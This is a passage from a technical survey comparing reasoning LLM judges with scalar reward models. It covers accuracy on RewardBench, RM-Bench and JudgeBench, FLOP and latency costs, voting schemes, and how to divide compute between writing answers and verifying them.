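Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning improved accuracy most, and at the lowest cost, in mathematics and coding on all three benchmarks. It improved accuracy little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes reduced it. Three of their examples show how this happens.

One JudgeBench problem requires finding how many times 7 divides 50 factorial. The numbers up to 50 include seven multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor of 7, so the answer is 8. Without reasoning, the judge chose a response that miscounted the factors of 7 in 49, because that response gave a more detailed explanation. With reasoning, the judge did the calculation and chose the correct response.

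In the second example, one answer attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose correctly with and without reasoning, so reasoning used extra compute without improving accuracy. In the third, a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge chose correctly without reasoning. With reasoning, it wrongly concluded that the intended answer was a different option, a 128 Hz tuning fork.

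Because these gains are uneven, Zhang and colleagues built a router that turns reasoning on only for some comparisons. Some judges, such as CAMEL and the model in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), have a fast and a slow mode for the same reason.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7B judge to reason, and compared it with a judge trained from the same base model on labelled examples. They sorted test questions into five domains and estimated the share in each that required reasoning to judge. The reasoning judge's lead in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, grew by about 2 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in that share. The fit is close, but it rests on five data points, and the judges differ in their training as well as in whether they reason.

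In the same paper, the researchers tested whether a longer analysis is better in itself. During training, they added a small bonus for any analysis of more than 120 tokens and a penalty for reaching the length limit. F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3, while agreement with the human verdicts stayed at 78.3%. The extra length therefore improved neither measure, although a test with a 120-token threshold is weak evidence about analyses that run to thousands of tokens.

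*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model that writes much longer analyses, with the team's own judge. Both are built on the 671B-parameter DeepSeek-V3. On RewardBench, R1 scored higher than the judge in the reasoning category (95.6% to 86.6%) but lower in safety (73.3% to 88.3%). The team tested R1 on a sample of only 300 questions because of its cost, so its category scores are imprecise, but gaps of 9 and 15 points are unlikely to be due to chance. R1 had no special training as a judge, which could explain its low safety score.

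### Votes as another way to spend

A developer can also use computation to judge the same pair several times and combine the verdicts. This helps only if the mistakes differ between judgments. If three verdicts from the non-reasoning Qwen3 4B judge had independent errors, a majority vote would raise its accuracy from 79% to about 89%. In the RewardBench study, combining three verdicts raised accuracy only to 80%, evidently because the model repeats most of its mistakes.

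Liu, Wang and colleagues designed their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to produce more varied judgments. It writes principles for the question, criticises the answers against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Voting adds up the scores from several samples, with the answers in shuffled order. Different samples apply different principles, and the sums distinguish answers more finely than a single score can. Eight votes raised the 27B version's average over several benchmarks by 2.7 points compared with one random sample. An ordinary pairwise judge built on the same base model gained 0.6 points.

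On RewardBench, the 27B judge scored 86.0% in a single pass and the 671B version scored 88.4%. With 32 votes, the 27B judge scored 88.5%, and the researchers concluded that voting can outperform a larger model.

They cannot when compute is measured in FLOPs, because the 671B model is a mixture of experts with only about 37B active parameters. One pass through it takes 1.4 times the arithmetic of a pass through the 27B model. The table assumes 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of analysis for both models.

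| Judge | RewardBench | Trillion FLOPs per comparison | Relative to one 671B pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, one pass | 86.0% | 135 | 0.7 |
| 27B, 8 votes | 87.7% | 1,080 | 6 |
| 27B, 32 votes | 88.5% | 4,320 | 23 |
| 27B, 8 votes, filtered | 89.8% | 2,160 | 12 |
| 671B, one pass | 88.4% | 185 | 1 |

With 32 votes, the smaller judge matches the larger one but uses 23 times the FLOPs. Prefix caching would avoid reprocessing the input for each vote, but would only reduce the factor to about 10. The first seven extra votes add 1.7 points, and the next 24 add only 0.8.

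The comparison also favours the smaller model because it received more training. Because they lacked resources, the researchers did not use reinforcement learning on any model above 27B, and they trained the larger models on fewer examples. Without reinforcement learning, the 27B judge scored 84.5% in one pass and 85.3% with eight votes, more than 3 points behind the 671B judge.

Filtered votes use computation better than plain ones. A second 27B model, a scalar scorer, rates each written judgment, and only the higher-rated half count. Under the table's assumption that the scorer reads the whole input and the analysis, filtering doubles the FLOPs per vote, but eight filtered votes still need half the computation of 32 plain ones and score 1.3 points higher. They also score higher than a single pass of the 671B model, but use 12 times the computation.

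Votes can substitute for memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 27B model occupies 54 GB and fits on one 80 GB card. The 671B model needs at least nine such cards even at one byte per parameter. The votes do not depend on one another, so a GPU can generate them in parallel, and Liu, Wang and colleagues expect about eight votes to add little delay. For someone with one card and few comparisons to make, voting may be the only way to reach 88%. In a training run with millions of comparisons, the GPUs are already busy, so every vote takes capacity from another judgment.

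Shorter analyses would reduce the compute needed for each vote. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes an 8B judge that reasons in a compressed internal form instead of writing out its full analysis. With five votes per comparison on the same eight GPUs, it ran more than six times as fast as an 8B judge that wrote its reasoning in words. It was more accurate on Chat Hard and on a test of staying on topic, but less accurate on ordinary chat.

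## When a larger or better-trained scalar scorer wins

A scalar scorer writes nothing, so its developer can spend the compute that a reasoning judge uses for its analysis on a larger scorer or on more training data. The case for doing so rests on three premises:

- The saving is large enough to pay for many more parameters or much more data.
- More parameters and more data make a scorer more accurate.
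- Accuracy on benchmarks carries over to the answers that the scorer will judge in use.

Recent results strongly support the premise about data, if someone checks the data. But using a scalar scorer instead of a judge saves too few FLOPs to run a much larger scorer, unless the judge writes very long analyses.

### What a larger scorer gains

The best evidence on size comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained eight scalar scorers with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Seven of them were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs and differ only in the base model.

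| Base model | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 85.2 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 90.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 93.4 | 81.6 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 89.9 | 76.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 93.0 | 81.1 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

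The Qwen3 scorers gain 8.4 points from 0.6B to 8B parameters, or about 2.2 points per doubling of size. The gain per doubling shrinks from 2.9 points at the small end to 1.5 between 4B and 8B.

The next table applies these rates, 1.5 to 2.2 points per doubling, to the break-even sizes worked out earlier for an 8B pairwise judge. It shows how large a scalar scorer could run on the judge's budget and how many points that scorer should gain over an 8B one.

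| Budget of the 8B judge | Scorer of equal cost | Doublings above 8B | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs, 1,000 tokens written | 10B | 0.3 | 0.5–0.7 |
| FLOPs, 4,000 tokens written | 22B | 1.5 | 2.2–3.2 |
| FLOPs, 16,000 tokens written | 70B | 3.1 | 4.7–6.9 |
| GPU time, 1,000 tokens, batches of 64 | 18B | 1.2 | 1.8–2.6 |
| GPU time, 1,000 tokens, one judgment at a time | 400B | 5.6 | 8–12 |

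In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, turning on reasoning in a Qwen3 8B judge added 5.7 points. If the judge writes a 1,000-token analysis, using the same FLOPs to run a larger scorer would add only about half a point. The larger scorer catches up only if the judge writes well over 10,000 tokens, or if the two are matched on latency instead of FLOPs and the GPU handles one judgment at a time. The last row also extrapolates the trend to 50 times the size of the largest model in the series, and a 400B scorer would need at least ten 80 GB GPUs at two bytes per parameter.

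These rates are rough because the gains from reasoning and from size come from different sets of benchmarks, and the two model families give different rates. The Llama scorers gain 8.7 points between 3B and 8B. The 8B Llama scorer also beats the 8B Qwen3 scorer by 6.5 points with the same size and data, so the choice of base model mattered about as much here as three doublings of size.

### What better data gains

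Better training data improved scalar scorers more than size did. Before this series, the best open scorer on the seven benchmarks was INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaging 73.8. The 1.7B Skywork scorer averages 75.2 with a fortieth of the parameters. It scores lower on RewardBench (90.3 vs. 95.1) and RewardBench 2 (68.3 vs. 76.5) but higher on the other five.

Qwen3 is a newer base model than Llama 3.1, which could explain part of this. But Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama 3.1 8B scorer on an early version of their data. After training on only 290,000 pairs, it passed the 70B scorer's average on six benchmarks. The two scorers share a model family, so the improvement must come mainly from the data.

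The team began with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Over eight rounds, annotators used search engines, code execution and language models to check a small share of the pairs. After each round, the researchers trained a scorer, looked for pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with human-checked examples in the prompt. In a second stage without human labour, two scorers filtered the remaining millions of pairs, and language models relabelled pairs where the scorer disagreed with the original label.

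Without this checking, more data hardly helped. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting scorer. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the scorer by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full protocol with external tools improved it by 3.2.

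The saved compute would have to pay for the training as well. One pass over 26 million pairs, at 1,000 tokens for each prompt with its answer, comes to 52 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter and token, three times as much as reading, so an 8B scorer needs about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or roughly 2,100 hours on one H100. The number of comparisons needed to recover this depends on the unit. Measured against the 8B judge that writes 1,000 tokens, it is about

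- 310 million comparisons in FLOPs,
- 58 million in GPU time with batches of 64,
- 1.6 million in GPU time with one judgment at a time.

These estimates leave out training the reasoning judge, which would lower the figures, and labelling, which would raise them. A developer who trains a scorer for a single project may therefore use more FLOPs on training than the scorer ever saves. Anyone who downloads a finished scorer, such as one of the publicly available Skywork models, avoids the training and labelling.

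### Two kinds of judge on the same 8B model

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* collects results for several judges, including a scalar scorer and reasoning judges that all start from Qwen3 8B. The table adds a newer judge from *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). This judge lists the differences between two answers, derives a rubric from those differences, and then chooses an answer.

| Judge built on Qwen3 8B | Writes an analysis | Preference pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
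|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | no | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| BR-RM | yes | roughly 100,000 | 91.0 | 85.0 | – |
| RIGHTDIFF | yes | 55,000 | 86.1 | 76.1 | – |
| F/S-RM, single-token mode | no | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| F/S-RM, reasoning mode | yes | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

The Skywork scorer and BR-RM have nearly the same average score across RewardBench and RM-Bench, 88.2 and 88.0. The scorer leads by 2.7 points on RewardBench, and BR-RM leads by 2.4 on RM-Bench. But according to timings by Jiao and colleagues, BR-RM takes hundreds of times as long per judgment as a scalar scorer of similar size.

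Gaps of two or three points between papers mean little, since the same model can score 64.7 on RM-Bench in the Skywork paper and 72.1 in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, as one of the older 8B Skywork scorers does. Scores differ between papers partly because some average over all comparisons and others over the four categories, as *RLBFF* points out.

The larger difficulty is the difference in training data. By estimate, the Skywork scorer learned from over 200 times as many pairs as BR-RM. The estimate for BR-RM is based on the 109,000 pairs that *RIGHTDIFF* collected from nearly the same four datasets.

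The two F/S-RM rows remove this difference because both modes belong to one model, trained on the same 20,000 pairs. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the single-token mode scores 77.6 and the reasoning mode 84.2, so writing an analysis adds 6.6 points. The Skywork scorer, trained on 1,300 times as many pairs, averages 83.2 without writing an analysis, which is 5.6 points above the single-token mode. On this backbone, then, a written analysis and a thousandfold increase in data raised the score by about the same amount. The comparison is approximate because the single-token mode reads both answers together and the scorer reads them separately.

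The imbalance in data is also partly due to the two designs. A scalar scorer learns from a pair by reading each answer once and updating its weights. Reinforcement learning for a reasoning judge typically requires several written analyses of the same pair, and both F/S-RM and RIGHTDIFF used eight. With 1,500 tokens of input and 1,000 of analysis, that takes about 13 times the FLOPs per pair, and much more time because the judge has to write the analyses. Training this way on 26 million pairs would require more than 200 million analyses. None of the reasoning judges in the table was trained on anywhere near that many pairs, so we can't tell from these results how accurate one would become with the scorer's data.

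Papers on reasoning judges sometimes omit the strongest scalar scorers. Chen and colleagues write that RIGHTDIFF surpasses all open-source reward models, but they leave Skywork-Reward-V2 out of their table. The Skywork scorer on the same 8B base beats RIGHTDIFF by 7.6 points on RewardBench and 6.5 on RM-Bench. Jiao and colleagues concluded that scalar scorers plateau on reasoning tasks, citing a 70B scorer with 70.9% on RM-Bench. Skywork's 8B scorers had already reached 82.6% and 92.8%, so the plateau came from the older training data.

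### Two comparisons from Nvidia

In two studies, a team at Nvidia trained both kinds of judge on closely related data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators, covering general chat, science, code and 13 languages other than English. They trained a scalar scorer from Llama 3.3 70B and a generative judge from a related 49B reasoning model. They had first tried to train the generative judge from the 70B model too, but failed, and concluded that this kind of judge has to start from a model that already reasons.

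| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar 70B | RM-Bench, generative 49B | JudgeBench, scalar 70B | JudgeBench, generative 49B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English parts only | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual part only | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2, an older set | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The generative judge wins seven of the eight comparisons, by about 3 points on average. The paper's summary compares the best scalar result on each benchmark with the best generative one, which gives smaller gains of 1.8 and 1.4 points. But the two best scalar results come from different scorers, one trained on the English data and one on the multilingual data. Someone who needs a single judge for both kinds of task would therefore lose more accuracy by choosing a scalar scorer than those smaller gains suggest.

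More data sometimes made the scalar scorer worse. Adding the multilingual data to the English data lowered its JudgeBench score from 73.7 to 68.9, while the generative judge's score rose from 73.4 to 75.1. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the generative judge adapts better to data with different standards.

They also estimate that the generative judge needs more than 100 times as much compute per judgment, but the two probably use a similar number of FLOPs. If a prompt and each of two answers have 500 tokens, the 70B scorer uses 280 trillion FLOPs to read the prompt with each answer. For the same number of FLOPs, a 49B judge can read the prompt and both answers once and write about 1,350 tokens. The generative judge's 3-point lead may therefore have required little or no extra arithmetic, although it certainly took more time. Averaging 32 judgments raised its scores on the full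 data to 84.0 and 78.6, using up to 32 times the compute.

In the later *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues helped the model that writes no analysis by giving it a principle to check the answer against. Its reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The training principles came from written comments on the HelpSteer3 answers. The team kept only the principles that annotators agreed on, which reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to 33,000 usable examples. Cleaner data again worked better than more data, since a looser filter that left 95,000 examples produced a less accurate model.

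| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scorer, 70B | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | under 0.1 s |
| Single-token model with a principle, 70B | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | under 0.1 s |
| Reasoning judge with a principle, 32B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | over 10 s |

On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the principle closes about 60% of the gap between the plain scorer and the reasoning judge, with no noticeable delay. Some of that gain depends on knowing the type of question in advance, because the researchers chose the best-fitting principle for each benchmark category. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the single-token model fell to 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench, where it lost most of its advantage over the plain scorer.

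The reasoning judge's lead comes from mathematics and code. On RM-Bench, it scores 92.0 in mathematics against 81.9 for the single-token model, but 80.4 against 85.3 in chat. PrincipleBench, the same team's set of 487 pairs, tests qualities such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. Every scalar or single-token model the team tested on it beat every generative judge. The pairs come from the same annotation project as the training data, which favours models trained on that data, but the team's own reasoning judge had that advantage too and still finished 7.8 points behind. Wang and colleagues suspect that judges built on reasoning models mainly assess whether an answer is correct and overlook its other qualities.

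Neither Nvidia study was designed to compare judges at equal FLOPs, and none of the other studies discussed here trains a scalar scorer and a reasoning judge with equal FLOPs. A proper test would train both from the same base model on the same preference data, and count the FLOPs for both training and judging. The Nvidia results come closest, but their two judges start from different base models, and the generative judge's base model had already been trained in reasoning.

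### Hard and unfamiliar comparisons

Developers often turn to reasoning judges because scalar scorers have failed on unfamiliar material. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is written in the more appealing style. DeepSeek-R1 got 78.9% of them right, against 46.6% for the leading 8B scalar scorer of 2024. But R1 is a larger model, with 37B active parameters, and with an analysis of 2,000 tokens it would use about eight times the FLOPs of the 8B scorer.

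The newer scalar scorers have overtaken R1 on this test, but only on one of their two base models.

| Judge | Writes an analysis | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | no | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 94.0 | 91.3 | 78.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | no | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | no | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
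| BR-RM, Qwen3 8B | yes | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 |
| F/S-RM, Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | yes | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| F/S-RM, Qwen3 8B, single-token mode | no | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |

On Qwen3 8B, both reasoning judges beat the Skywork scorer on the hard comparisons, by 6 and 17 points, and lose slightly on the easy ones. But F/S-RM's single-token mode, which writes no reasoning, also beats the scorer on the hard comparisons, by 11 points. A judge can therefore learn to ignore style without reasoning at length. Reading both answers side by side may help, as may the choice of training pairs.

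*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows how much the training pairs matter. Its English and multilingual scalar scorers use the same base model and loss. When both answers are concise, each scorer picks the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer is longer, the English scorer falls to 59.8% and the multilingual one only to 78.3%. Across all the hard comparisons, the multilingual scorer reaches 80.0%, slightly above R1.

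Scalar scorers remain weaker on tasks where the judge has to work out the answer. The next table gives JudgeBench results from the Skywork paper. It includes OpenAI's o3-mini, a general reasoning model, at its highest effort setting.

| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 70.1 | 76.6 | 59.1 | 67.5 |
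| Reasoning | 67.3 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 82.1 | 89.3 | 80.4 | 87.5 |
| Coding | 73.8 | 78.6 | 92.9 | 100 |
| Overall | 73.3 | 80.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 |

The better Skywork scorer leads clearly on knowledge questions and narrowly in mathematics, but trails in logical reasoning and coding. The coding category has only 42 pairs, so the scorer's 14-point gap to R1 amounts to six pairs. The training data may explain some of the weakness in logic, since reasoning problems make up only 2.2% of the Skywork prompts. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. JudgeBench's rule against contradictory verdicts sharply lowers some generative judges' scores. One 8B judge in the *RLBFF* comparison scored 77.1% when the better answer came first, 65.1% when it came second, and 62.6% when both verdicts had to be right.

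### Whether the benchmark resembles the use

A high benchmark score supports choosing a scalar scorer only if the benchmark rewards what the developer wants. HelpSteer3's code annotators considered readable comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench's coding section tests only correctness. The scalar scorer trained only on those annotators' judgments got just 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs right. It might still be a good choice for a coding assistant whose users care about readable programs.

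RewardBench is a particularly poor guide. In its mathematics pairs, the correct answer often appears in a box and the wrong one after the heading "# Answer", so a scorer can pick the right one by its formatting. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, scores on seven newer tests did not reliably rise. Of the 20 best models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

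Overlap between training data and benchmarks could also inflate the Skywork scores. The team removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. A second search for shorter matches, which also covered the answers, found no real overlap. Such searches detect copied text but not general similarity. Over 99% of the dataset contains prompts or answers written by language models, and several of the benchmarks also use such answers. A scorer may do well on both because it has learned how language models write.

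The evidence still favours the scalar scorer for ordinary chat. One of the seven benchmarks contains 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask their own questions and choose between two anonymous answers. The 8B Qwen3 scorer agreed with 70.6% of these votes and the 8B Llama scorer with 77.3%. J1-Llama-70B, a reasoning judge almost nine times their size, agreed with 66.3%. Training a policy is a harder test than any of these benchmarks because, as it learns, the policy may find answers that the scorer overrates.

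## Dividing a fixed budget between writing answers and checking them

A judge can also be useful after training, when someone wants one good answer to a hard question. A language model, the solver, samples N answers, and the judge helps choose among them. If the solver and judge share a fixed compute budget, every check leaves less for writing answers. More answers raise the chance that at least one is correct, and better checks raise the chance of choosing it. Researchers have compared scalar scorers with reasoning judges in this setting at equal total compute.

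### Four ways to choose an answer

- Majority vote, also called self-consistency, chooses the final answer that occurs most often. It needs no judge.
- Best-of-N chooses the sample with the highest score.
- Weighted voting adds up the scores of all samples with the same final answer and chooses the largest total.
- Pessimistic voting, which Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, introduced, averages the scores for each final answer and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as more samples agree. With one score per sample, the penalty is α · ln N / (n + 1), where n is the number of samples with that answer and α sets the strength.

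In this invented example, a solver has written eight solutions to a math problem.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score | Average minus penalty, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

Majority vote selects 12, best-of-N selects 40, and the other two rules select 15. If α were 0.1, pessimistic voting would also select 40, because it would give the scores more weight relative to the votes.

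A majority vote fails when the solver often makes the same mistake. Best-of-N fails when the judge overrates a single wrong answer, and a larger sample gives the judge more chances to do so. All the rules except best-of-N need final answers that a program can match with one another, so they suit mathematics and multiple-choice questions but not essays.

### Reasoning judges against a plain vote

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a reasoning judge is worth its share of the budget. They used one model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, both to write S answers and to check each answer V times. If a check is λ times as long as an answer, the total cost is proportional to

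S · (1 + λV).

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and a copy trained on checks written by GPT-4o judged the answers. With 32 checks per answer, the judge matched the accuracy of the majority vote with a quarter as many answers but about 16 times as much compute. At λ = 2, writing an answer and checking it 32 times takes 65 times as much compute as writing it alone.

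Across all the numbers of checks tested, the judge first matched the vote at 8 times the compute. This factor varied widely between experiments, as the table shows.

| Solver and judge | Benchmark | Compute needed to match the vote | Largest reported gain over the vote | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
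| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

AIME is a harder high-school competition with 30 problems a year. According to the paper's summary, matching the vote takes "up to 8×" the compute, but two of the paper's experiments needed more. QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained to reason at length, needed the least extra compute for its gain.

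The judge eventually outperforms the vote because the vote stops improving. In the main experiment, the vote levelled off at about 128 answers, and further samples only repeated the same majority. Checking helped most on the hardest MATH problems, where it raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to the vote. Without fine-tuning, the 8B judge needed up to 16 times the compute to match the fine-tuned version.

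Singhi and colleagues chose answers by best-of-N, which ignores how many samples gave the same answer. Weighted or pessimistic voting uses that count and might have lowered the compute their judge needed.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports a similar result for Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers. Using the same number of tokens, both methods performed worse than repeated sampling on models with 1.5B to 7B parameters.

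### How many checks each answer should get

Singhi and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a given budget C. For the 8B Llama model, the best number of answers grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per answer as C^0.39. A budget ten times larger therefore calls for 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many checks of each. They advise increasing answers 1.5 to 2 times faster than checks, where "faster" refers to the ratio of these exponents. The ratio was 1.5 for this model, 1.6 for the 70B Llama and 2.3 for Qwen2.5 7B.

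In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested an adapted version of this rule on other data. With real language-model judges, it came within 0.05 percentage points of the best possible division on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and within 1.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a third test, with a simulated judge, it fell 12 points short, mainly because the adapted rule always used the strongest solver, which was too expensive for the smallest budgets, so this result reveals little about the exponents.

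A formula from the same paper explains why extra checks sometimes do nothing. Suppose that an answer is correct with probability p, and that the judge accepts correct answers at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f. If the system picks at random among accepted answers, its success rate on that question approaches

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

as the number of answers grows. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. For a question the solver gets right half the time, those rates limit success to 65%, however many answers the solver writes.

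Taking the majority vote of nine judge calls would raise the limit if it rejected more wrong answers. On MATH-500 it accepted slightly more of them, 53%, because a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. The nine calls changed Iyengar's measured success by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and success rose by 4.8 points with 64 answers per question. A developer can find the right number of checks only by testing the judges on labelled answers.

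### A small scalar scorer against a large reasoning judge

Montgomery and colleagues added a scalar scorer to the comparison. Their solver, a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, worked on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, among other tests. The scorer had 1.5B parameters and was trained on correct and incorrect solutions to about 11,000 problems. It read only the final write-up of each solution because including the solver's long reasoning made it less accurate.

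The reasoning judge was Heimdall, which Shi and Jin trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 32B model that served as the solver. Heimdall was also trained on this solver's answers, which should have helped it here.

The next table shows the accuracy of the scalar scorer with 32 answers per question.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
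| One answer, no selection | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Scalar scorer alone (best-of-N) | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Scalar scorer, weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Scalar scorer, pessimistic voting | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The scorer alone is less accurate than the majority vote on all three mathematics tests. Combining the two beats the majority vote alone on all four tests, by 0.8 to 2.5 points, though the lead on AIME 2025 is less than one problem out of 30. The published margins of error, about half a point, reflect only the random choice of answers and would be wider if they also allowed for a different set of problems.

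The scorer's advantage is that it costs almost nothing next to the solver:

| Step, for 32 answers to one AIME 2025 problem | FLOPs | Seconds on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 |
| Scoring them with the 1.5B scalar scorer | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 |
| Checking each once with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Checking each twice with Heimdall | 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 |

The scalar scorer adds 2% to the FLOPs needed to write the answers and 0.1% to the time. One check by Heimdall takes more FLOPs than writing the answer.

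With the same total compute, the scalar scorer can choose from about four times as many answers as Heimdall. The table below gives estimated answer counts, based on the compute figures above and two checks per answer for Heimdall, the setting where it performed best. Both judges use pessimistic voting.

| Total FLOPs per problem | Answers with the scalar scorer | Answers with Heimdall | Scalar scorer's lead in points |
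|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 | 2 | 6.1 |
| 1 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 34 | 9 | 0 |

Heimdall is more accurate than the scalar scorer above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. When the budget is measured in time, Heimdall overtakes it at 22.5 minutes per problem. With only one check per answer, Heimdall remained less accurate at every number of answers sampled, up to 128.

The paper's best-known figure is the scalar scorer's 15.3-point lead at 13.8 minutes. That is just enough time to write one answer (273 seconds) and have Heimdall check it twice (552 seconds). The checks cannot improve the result because there is no other answer to choose. In the same time, the solver could write 16 answers for the scalar scorer to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for Heimdall to check four answers, the lead is only 2.8 points.

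### Model size and written analysis

The 76-fold difference in FLOPs between the two judges comes mostly from model size. Heimdall has 21 times as many parameters, so the number of tokens accounts for only a factor of about 3.5. Montgomery and colleagues didn't test a 32B scalar scorer or a 1.5B reasoning judge, so the table's FLOPs for those two are estimates, scaled from the measured FLOPs by model size.

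| Judge | FLOPs to check 32 answers once | Share of the FLOPs for writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B scalar scorer | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2% |
| 1.5B reasoning judge (estimate) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7% |
| 32B scalar scorer (estimate) | 8.7 × 10¹⁵ | 44% |
| 32B reasoning judge, Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 155% |

A 1.5B reasoning judge would use fewer FLOPs than a 32B scalar scorer, so the experiment supports using a small judge at least as much as it supports using a scalar one. A single round of Heimdall's checks should take about 1,700 seconds, or 1,000 times as long as the scalar scores. Model size accounts for a factor of 21 in that difference, and written analysis for a factor of nearly 50.

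It is uncertain whether a larger scalar scorer would have done better. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.5B- and 7B-parameter scalar scorers that guided a 7B solver while it was still writing. The 1.5B scorer scored every step, and the 7B scorer scored every second step to save compute. At equal total FLOPs, the 7B scorer did better only when the budget was high.

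The 2% overhead also depends on the solver being much larger than its scorer. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) pairs a 7B scorer with solvers of 1.5B to 4B parameters, so the scorer needs roughly two to five times as many FLOPs to read a token as the solver needs to write one.

### Why the crossover moves

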